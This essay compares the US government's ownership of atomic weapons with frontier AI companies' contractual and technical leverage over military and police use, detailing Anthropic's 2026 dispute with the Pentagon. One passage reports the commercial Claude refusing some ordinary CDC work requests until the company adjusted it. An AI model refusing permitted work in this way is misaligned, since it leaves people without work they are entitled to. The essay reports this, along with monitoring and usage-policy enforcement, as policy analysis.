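# Frontier AI companies as checks on executive power and as its partners

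## The atomic bomb as government property and AI as a commercial product

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell these models to businesses, the public and government agencies. Because they own the models, they have some control over how the US government uses them. A company can refuse a government use, attach conditions to it, sell without conditions, or lobby for what the president wants. This control became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) could not agree on terms for military use of Anthropic's model, Claude.

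The executive is the president and the departments and agencies that answer to the president, as distinct from Congress, the courts and the states. A check is anything that stops, delays, narrows or exposes a use of executive power. A partner is a company that gives the executive capability, money or political support it would otherwise lack. One company can be both at once. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Claude was the only AI authorized to handle classified information when the Pentagon dropped it. Anthropic was a close partner of the military while it was trying to narrow what the military could do with the model.

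The BGR article suggests that the nuclear arms race may be the dispute's only true parallel. The comparison is most helpful for understanding who decides how a technology is used when we look at where the two cases differ. The US government owned the atomic bomb and nearly everything needed to make one.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Government ownership of the atomic bomb began during the Second World War with the Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. Officials filed patent applications on the project's inventions, partly for fear that an outsider would patent them first. The patent office stamped the applications secret and stored them in a vault. By the end of the war, the government held patents on practically everything in the field, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explained in a report by the public broadcaster WVIA (2008).

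Congress then made government ownership the general rule through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The Act moved the program from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Section 4 made the Commission the sole owner of every plant that produced fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Act made it a crime for anyone else to own such a plant.

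Section 5 gave the Commission title to the material, including any that a private laboratory lawfully produced with its own money. The laboratory could claim compensation and, with permission, keep the material on its premises. Private firms could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a license to transfer it in any important quantity.

Under section 6, only the Commission, or someone acting with its authorization, could make weapons. The Commission needed the president's express consent to do so, renewed at least once a year. The president could also direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

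Section 11 abolished patents on anything useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It also required anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose to send the Commission a complete description, normally within sixty days. If a chemical company had found a cheaper way to make plutonium in 1947, entirely at its own expense, it would have had no plant in which to try the method at scale. It could not have patented the method or owned the plutonium, and the law would have required it to tell the government how the method worked.

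### The "born secret" rule

Section 10 extended government control to knowledge. It created "restricted data", a category that Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, calls new and sweeping. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

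For most government secrets, an official must first decide that a particular piece of information needs protection, but restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until officials release it. It is therefore called "born secret" or "born classified". Information counts as restricted data because of its subject matter alone, "without regard to its source", as the House Committee on Government Operations put it in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). On this reading, a physicist with no security clearance, working from library books, could produce a secret and have no right to publish it.

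The government took that reading to court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that Morland's own original work could be restricted data, without claiming that he had seen classified documents. Goodale, a columnist for the *New York Law Journal*, quoted a brief in which the government's lawyers tied the rule to ownership. They wrote that the idea was "not so surprising", given that Congress had been declaring the production of fissionable materials a government monopoly.

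Judge Robert Warren barred publication, though he did not rule expressly on the "born secret" rule. The case became moot when a third party published similar sensitive material, so no appeals court decided the point. There are good reasons to doubt that the rule would have survived. A law review article that the House committee reprinted found considerable evidence that Congress had only the government's own information in mind. It also argued that controls on privately generated data almost certainly violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The claim to own knowledge was therefore the weakest part of the monopoly, since the claims to plants, material and weapons met no such difficulty.

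### Contractors without a say over use

Private companies nevertheless did much of the work. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The engineering firm Kellex designed K-25, a vast uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Union Carbide operated it. Union Carbide also bought uranium ore through a subsidiary. Many of these firms came in "kicking and screaming", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), because they already had heavy war contracts and thought the government was asking for the impossible.

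The companies could have declined, and Du Pont nearly did, because critics had accused it of profiteering from gunpowder in the First World War. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, appealed to patriotism and told the company that President Roosevelt wanted the work to go ahead. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes the Du Pont engineer Crawford Greenewalt, who later recalled that with that assurance, taking part became ["a question of patriotic duty"].

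Du Pont then negotiated terms that protected its money and reputation. It took a fee of one dollar over its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a history published by the Energy Department. The government agreed to cover any losses and to let the company leave nine months after the fighting ended. The terms gave Du Pont no say over what the Army did with the plutonium, which belonged to the government.

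Executives did once meet the people deciding about the bomb. On June 1, 1945, the heads of Du Pont and Westinghouse, with senior men from Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, appeared before the Interim Committee, a small group that advised the secretary of war on atomic policy. According to Gosling, they strengthened the committee's belief that the United States led the Soviet Union by three to ten years in production facilities. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone asked them whether or where to drop the bomb.

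Du Pont left Hanford in 1946, over the protests of Groves and the secretary of war. General Electric replaced it and in return received a government-owned laboratory near its home plant for work on atomic power, according to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*. General Electric also reserved the right to withdraw if Congress passed atomic legislation it found unacceptable. Both companies therefore had real power to leave. But the government kept the reactors, the plutonium and the secret data, so Du Pont's departure caused the executive little trouble beyond some anxious negotiation. A few years later, Du Pont returned to build the hydrogen bomb plant, again for one dollar, as Time reported in *How to Make a Buck*.

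### The Franck Report

Some of the project's scientists tried to influence the bomb's use. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a memorandum for the secretary of war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against an unannounced attack on Japan. The committee argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because the basic science was common knowledge. It warned that an arms race would then leave the United States badly exposed, because so much of its industry and population lay in a few large cities. The committee believed that only an international agreement could prevent this, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust any agreement required. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United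 Nations.

They also argued that even if no agreement was possible, using the bomb early would only start the arms race sooner, and the country would do better to wait and build up its stockpile.

The committee members wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, and officials did not treat their report as authoritative. Franck took it to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Franck left it with an assistant, and it is uncertain whether Stimson read it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The Interim Committee had already recommended an attack without warning. On June 16 its scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

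The dissenters also could not lawfully turn to the public. The report was classified secret and carried a warning about the Espionage Act, and military censors inked out some of its sentences. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a censored version in May 1946, nine months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

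### Checks inside the state

Other public bodies provided what restraint there was on the atomic program after the war. Five civilians ran the Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, grounds that did not include disagreement with him. Army and Navy officers advised the Commission through a liaison committee, and if the service secretaries backed the officers in a dispute with the Commission, the president settled it.

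Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from either chamber belonging to the same party. The Act required the Commission to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", and all bills on atomic energy went to the committee. Before the Commission could license a civilian use of atomic energy, it had to report on that use, and Congress then had ninety days in session to object.

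These were substantial checks on production, secrecy and spending, but they put almost no limit on the use of the weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the Act made the president the mediator between civilian and military authorities but set no rule about using the weapons. Neither the commissioners nor the members of the Joint Committee had a vote on whether to use them.

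### Where AI differs

Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models. Investors and customers finance them, whereas the government reimbursed Du Pont's costs and took the product. AI developers also employ the people who know how to build the models, which limits what the government can achieve by compulsion. Understanding AI argued in *The Pentagon is making a mistake* that officials might be able to force Anthropic to train a new model for the military, but could not force it to train a good one, because the company would be unlikely to assign its best researchers. Those employees can also resign, or they can protest publicly, as more than 3,000 Google workers did over a Pentagon project.

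Companies also control the system once it is running. Even for classified work, Anthropic's Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and Pentagon staff reached it through software made by Palantir, a data analysis company. The military therefore relied on three private firms whenever it used Claude this way.

Private ownership does not by itself give a supplier a say in how the government uses its product. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford uses the missile maker Raytheon as an example of a private contractor that does not choose targets. He calls the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes "an entirely defensible principle". But a missile becomes government property on delivery, while a model generally reaches its users as a continuing service, with the developer's training and rules built into it.

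This troubles officials because they may need a company's permission to use its AI, whereas the government did not need Du Pont's permission to use the atomic bomb. In a disputed account from a defense official cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that officials could call and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that it had agreed to missile defense.

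Civilian customers give a company income that does not depend on the government and a reason to keep limits in place. Built In observed in *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* that AI developers want boundaries that protect their legitimacy and their wider market. But civilian customers also give the executive more to threaten. Many businesses do some work for the military, so a measure that makes them drop a supplier can do that supplier far more damage than the loss of one contract. Astral Codex Ten judged in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that such a measure could be fatal to Anthropic.

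A company also controls only its own model. If the government dislikes Anthropic's rules, it can buy from a competitor, as Understanding AI recommended. This puts the executive in a similar position to Groves in 1946, when he was looking for another firm to run the government's reactors at Hanford, except that a new AI supplier has to provide its own model.

A company that wants to restrain the executive has these means:

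- Contract terms: it can write its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models, into the agreement.
- Technical control: it can train a model to decline certain requests, and add filters and monitoring to block or detect forbidden uses.
- Refusal: it can turn down a contract, or give one up.
- Public speech: it can tell Congress, the press and voters what the government has asked for.
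- Lawsuits: it can ask a court to stop the government from punishing it or exceeding the law.

The executive can press a company in these ways:

- Contracts: agencies can reward companies that accept their terms and cancel the work of those that do not.
- Exclusion: the Pentagon can designate a company a supply chain risk, which, as The New York Times explained in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), keeps its technology out of the department's own work and out of its contractors' work for the government.
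- Compulsion: officials can invoke laws such as the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, to order a company to serve defense needs.
- Secrecy: agencies can classify what a company does for them or finds out, a power that matters more as they take an interest in models that companies have not released.
- Regulation: the president and the agencies can tighten or relax the rules on what companies may build, sell and export.

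The threat of legal action may be enough. At hearings on the *Progressive* case in 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the Energy Department's key weapon was the threat of using the Atomic Energy Act, rather than the law itself. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, replied that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases". The House Committee on Government Operations printed the exchange in its report.

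## Company rules on military and police use before 2026

AI companies began writing limits on government use of their technology about eight years before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and several relaxed those limits from 2024 onward. No law required the limits, so each company could change or drop its own whenever it saw reason to.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that the technology helped drone operators identify images on the battlefield. According to BNN Bloomberg (2018), it was a small deal in which Google was a subcontractor, and executives in the company's cloud division saw it as a way to win more lucrative defense work. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) later described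 it as a major contract.

As news of the deal spread inside Google, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". According to extracts in *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018), they argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to third parties, and that the contract would damage the brand and make it harder to recruit. At least a dozen people resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Some critics had narrower objections. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, supported selling the defense industry services such as Gmail but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons.

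On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. Google worked on Maven for the remaining nine months rather than cancel the contract and, as The Intercept noted, made no promise to avoid other military AI contracts.

The same month, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google gave up much less than the employees had asked, saying it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

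Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academic letter against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong". He thought the surveillance pledge left too much room for interpretation, because standards differ around the world. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked, in remarks republished by Stanford CIS in *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. The weapons pledge was also open to interpretation. Software that picks out objects in drone footage could "directly facilitate" injury, depending on what the drone's operators do next, and the principles left that judgment to Google.

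The protest led Google to leave Maven, but the Pentagon continued the program with a more willing supplier. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program of record (one with an established place in the defense budget), according to Tom's Hardware in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Nolan recounts that the protest also made Google wary of defense projects for some years.

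### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2024

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the new version, OpenAI told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but removed the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

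OpenAI first explained that it wanted a clearer document, with universal principles that ordinary users could remember. A spokesperson later added a more specific reason. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools for open-source software, and it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this, as Army Technology reported. The spokesperson also said the new policy still prohibited everyone, including the military, from using the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

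Critics thought the change went further than that. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new wording put compliance with the law ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that a ban on weapons leaves a company free to support the systems around them, such as command and control. The old ban may not have achieved much. OpenAI had declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested military personnel were already using it for paperwork.

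Anthropic instead kept a strict public policy and made exceptions by contract. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from June 6 of that year, banned the design of weapons. It also banned tracking people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications or predictive policing". Police could not use Claude for "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", apart from back-office work and some data analysis to find missing persons. But the policy allowed Anthropic to agree to different restrictions with particular government customers if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

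Anthropic described the first of these exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic argued that early warning could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. The company said it was adapting its terms to governments' missions and legal authorities.

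By January 2026, the exceptions in Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had grown to include offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the lawsuit that followed Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. The policy still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions at the center of that break. Anyone who read only the public policy would have thought the military was under much tighter rules than it was.

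Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Its acceptable use policy for Llama banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies could use the models, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The ban stayed in place for others. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models did better than China's. A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older version of Llama. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not take back a model that someone had already downloaded.

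### Google's change in 2025

In February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden applications, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. It replaced the list with a general promise of human oversight and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights.

In *Responsible AI*, a post published when Google dropped its ban on weapons, the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a difficult geopolitical landscape. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. It also said that organizations could increasingly rely on common standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. These are reasons to cooperate with democratic governments, but they do not by themselves explain why Google needed to drop the ban, since its 2018 principles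 had already allowed it to work with the military in many areas.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. A few years earlier, opposition from Google's staff had made a small military subcontract untenable, and OpenAI's policy had banned all military use.

### How a usage policy binds

A usage policy has force because a customer accepts it in a contract. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal agencies that buy Claude through Carahsoft, a reseller, allow an agency and its users to use Claude only in compliance with the usage policy. The agency must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its use.

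Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms required customers to make "reasonable efforts" to hold their own users to the rules. Under such terms, enforcement depends partly on whether a contractor is willing to police the agency that pays it.

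Anthropic's ability to detect a breach varies with the product. For ordinary customers, its staff monitor use, and automatic safeguards can block some outputs. If staff suspect a violation, they can warn the customer or slow, suspend or end the service, according to Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*. An agency that runs Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud is harder to monitor because Anthropic has no technical access to the content there.

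Anthropic could see almost nothing of how Claude Gov was used. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the tool could not intervene. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use. Anthropic also told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in making this argument, because officials were accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems, but the government did not rebut its evidence in the California case.

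Even if a company discovers a breach, its options against a federal agency are limited. The Carahsoft terms let Anthropic suspend or end the service over a breach, but only as federal law permits. Anthropic must bring any claim against the agency under the Contract Disputes Act, which governs contractors' claims against the government. Until the claim is finally resolved, Anthropic must keep performing and comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, who is a government official. If Anthropic learned that an agency was using Claude to track people without their consent, and the agency denied that this broke the terms, Anthropic might have to keep supplying Claude during the dispute.

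The terms also make it hard to tighten the rules later. A change to the usage policy normally does not apply until the agency's next order or purchase, and the agency can negotiate over changes it considers material. The terms provide little financial deterrent against breaking the policy. Most damages are capped at the fees from the previous twelve months, and federal agencies, unlike ordinary customers, do not have to defend Anthropic against third-party claims that result from their violations.

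A model's training can restrict its use without anyone monitoring that use. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Claude Gov has looser training from the start. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes it as less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Training therefore restricts use only as long as the company wants it to, and a company that wants government customers has good reasons to loosen the restrictions.

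A company has the most control before a customer starts using its model, when it can still refuse to sign a contract or to make an exception. The clearest example from before 2026 concerns the police.

### Refusals to law enforcement contractors

In August 2025 Anthropic announced new wording for its rules on law enforcement, effective September 15. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described this as a clarification that did not change what the company allowed. The rules still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, while permitting back-office work and some analysis.

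Two days after the new wording took effect, the news site Semafor reported a conflict over these rules. Two senior officials told its technology editor that contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies had recently asked Anthropic for exceptions for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic had refused. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) added that Anthropic limited use by the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement because those agencies conduct surveillance.

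The officials said the refusals had deepened hostility to Anthropic inside the Trump administration. They worried that the company was enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons, and using vague terms so that it could interpret them broadly. One said Anthropic was in effect making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Albergotti wrote that the White House had championed American AI companies and expected loyalty in return.

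Anthropic has confirmed only part of this account. Its restrictions on surveillance were public, and it had said in August that it was keeping them. The only sources for the refusals are two anonymous officials. Albergotti did not identify a contractor or describe a particular request, and Anthropic declined to comment. When Gizmodo followed up in *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, an Anthropic representative discussed Claude Gov and its federal security approval. An unnamed source said that agencies were using Claude for national security work, including cybersecurity, but that the usage policy restricted domestic surveillance. This makes the refusals plausible but does not establish what Anthropic refused.

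The officials' charge of political bias is weaker than their complaint that the policy was vague. Anthropic had banned nearly all official police use in June 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the officials gave no example of the company making a more favorable decision for anyone else. Anthropic may have enforced the policy selectively, but Albergotti's article contains no evidence of this beyond the officials' suspicion. Albergotti did find that the policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. The 2024 version depended on whether the person being monitored had consented. Criminal suspects rarely consent, so the ban could cover surveillance that a judge had approved. OpenAI banned only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable.

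Albergotti also compared Claude with ordinary software such as Microsoft Excel, which an agency can use to count anything, including weapons. An agency that buys access to an AI model may be unable to use it for part of its work. He expected Anthropic's politics to hurt its government business eventually, though he thought the quality of its models was protecting it for the time being.

### What the rules stopped

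The police case probably caused more inconvenience than Google's exit from Maven, because the contractors had fewer alternatives. According to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only leading model with clearance for top secret work. A contractor that needed a model with that clearance could not simply switch to OpenAI, whose rules were more permissive. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic's refusals at least delayed some surveillance work. The delay would last only until a competitor obtained the same clearance.

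The effect of the military restrictions is harder to judge. Anthropic said in its complaint that the Pentagon had never raised a problem with its use of Claude under the usage policy. Perhaps no unit wanted to do what the policy forbade, or some wanted to but complied, or some broke the rules without Anthropic finding out. The lack of objections does suggest that the restrictions had not obstructed much of what the Pentagon was trying to do with Claude.

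Google's rules were mainly the result of employee pressure, and employees had less influence by the time the company dropped the rules. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers. She also said that Google had learned from the Maven protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. Hundreds of employees signed a letter of protest when Google agreed to classified military work in 2026, but the company went ahead.

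## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term

For most of a year, the Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, without objecting to either. In the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop them. Anthropic refused, the administration excluded the company from military work, and by October 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Much of the detail is public only because Anthropic sued. In the lawsuit, the government had to file the emails between the two sides, and officials and executives gave sworn accounts of their meetings.

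### Claude's military use before the dispute

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, which could analyze documents marked top secret. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency also gave it a top secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects.

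Anthropic's restrictions were in force when the agency granted the clearance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court, quotes department officials who had described Claude as "far and away the best" model.

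The military used OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon therefore had no substitute ready for its classified work when the dispute began.

### The Pentagon's demand

The talks that led to the break were about offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff AI tools for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two.

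Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and under secretary for research and engineering. Between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, they exchanged emails on the substance of the restrictions and traded draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. In a passage titled "Clarifying 'Responsible AI' at the DoW", he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The order made the Pentagon's negotiating position a department-wide rule, so a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to it. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing all four of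 its main AI suppliers to accept the same standard, and an official told Axios that one of the three besides Anthropic had done so.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability. Models like Claude make mistakes and sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act with little human supervision. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given that an error could kill American soldiers or civilians. This argument would weaken as models improved.

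On surveillance, Anthropic similarly worried that Claude might break the law by accident, by collecting more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that the law was out of date because AI, in Amodei's words, "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully hold millions of location records, purchase records and social media posts, but it could never employ enough analysts to read them all, and this has protected most people's privacy. A model could read everything and assemble a profile of each person, perhaps without any single step being illegal, so a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not protect against this.

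In an email of January 15, Amodei presented the restrictions as technical advice, writing that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. But the company also had other motives. The same month, he published an essay that called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic also told the court that dropping the restrictions would erode the purpose for which its founders had created the company. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to see the restrictions as a political and moral position as well as a technical one.

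### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto

The Pentagon objected mainly that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. When Hegseth met Amodei, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold such a veto. In early February, Michael complained more bluntly to the press about a company that sells AI to the department but won't "let it do Department of War things".

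A senior administration official made a more practical argument to Axios, saying that there was considerable gray area around what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic. This is a real difficulty. If a model ranks fifty targets and an officer approves them all in a few minutes, lawyers might disagree about whether the officer or the software made the decision. Somebody has to settle the question, and a contract with restrictions at least lets the supplier dispute the answer.

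Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a sworn declaration, he traced this to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic denied ever asking for an approval role, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it had sought anything beyond the usage policy.

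Both sides may have been describing the same offer. Anthropic could see exceptions as a way to make its restrictions more flexible, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to wait for a company's permission to use one.

### The operation to capture Maduro

Officials cited one episode as proof that the problem was real. In January 2026, the US military used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to the official who spoke to Axios, an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid, in a way that implied Anthropic might disapprove because people had been shot.

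Anthropic denied this. A spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The denial does not rule out that an Anthropic employee asked a technical question and somebody at Palantir took it as disapproval.

Michael later told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor, which supports the department's operations, about the use of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called this the "Operation Incident" and did not name Maduro in its account, but the details fit. The court noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop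 the use, and he wrote that the existing contract terms clearly permitted it. Nobody disputed that, before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection.

On this evidence, Anthropic did not obstruct the raid or try to. Officials could still take the question as a warning that the company might object to a later operation, and Michael listed it among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk.

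### The February 24 ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, by Anthropic's account, said he would love to work with the company. He did not say that the models were unsafe or insecure. At the end of the meeting, he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

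Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other orders. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities, and willful disobedience is a crime. Presidents delegate these powers to departments, and the Pentagon routinely attaches priority ratings to its orders. A factory that makes valves for both oil companies and the Navy, for example, must fill the Navy's rated order first.

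The Defense Production Act works most simply when the government wants more of a product, or wants it sooner. Hegseth wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic did not offer, since the company had never supplied a model to any customer without a usage policy. Federal rules on rated orders generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Hegseth would probably have had to go to court over whether a ban on surveillance counts as a term of sale. The technical side would have been easier, because the two restrictions on Claude Gov were contract clauses and the Pentagon could have kept using the model it already had without Anthropic retraining it.

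Critics thought the two threats contradicted each other. Anthropic called the threat to commandeer Claude paradoxical, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California observed that using the Defense Production Act would have meant the company was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it". The supply chain laws cover the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert government systems, and an official who sincerely feared sabotage by Anthropic would not want to force the company to provide more software.

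As bargaining tactics, though, the threats were consistent, because either one would have freed the Pentagon from the restrictions, by removing the supplier or by overriding its terms. But the supply chain laws require a finding of danger, and a wish for better contract terms does not meet that requirement.

### The refusal and the exclusion

Amodei publicly refused the term on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to it. He said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and that some were beyond what current technology could do safely.

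President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it was unhelpful during that period.

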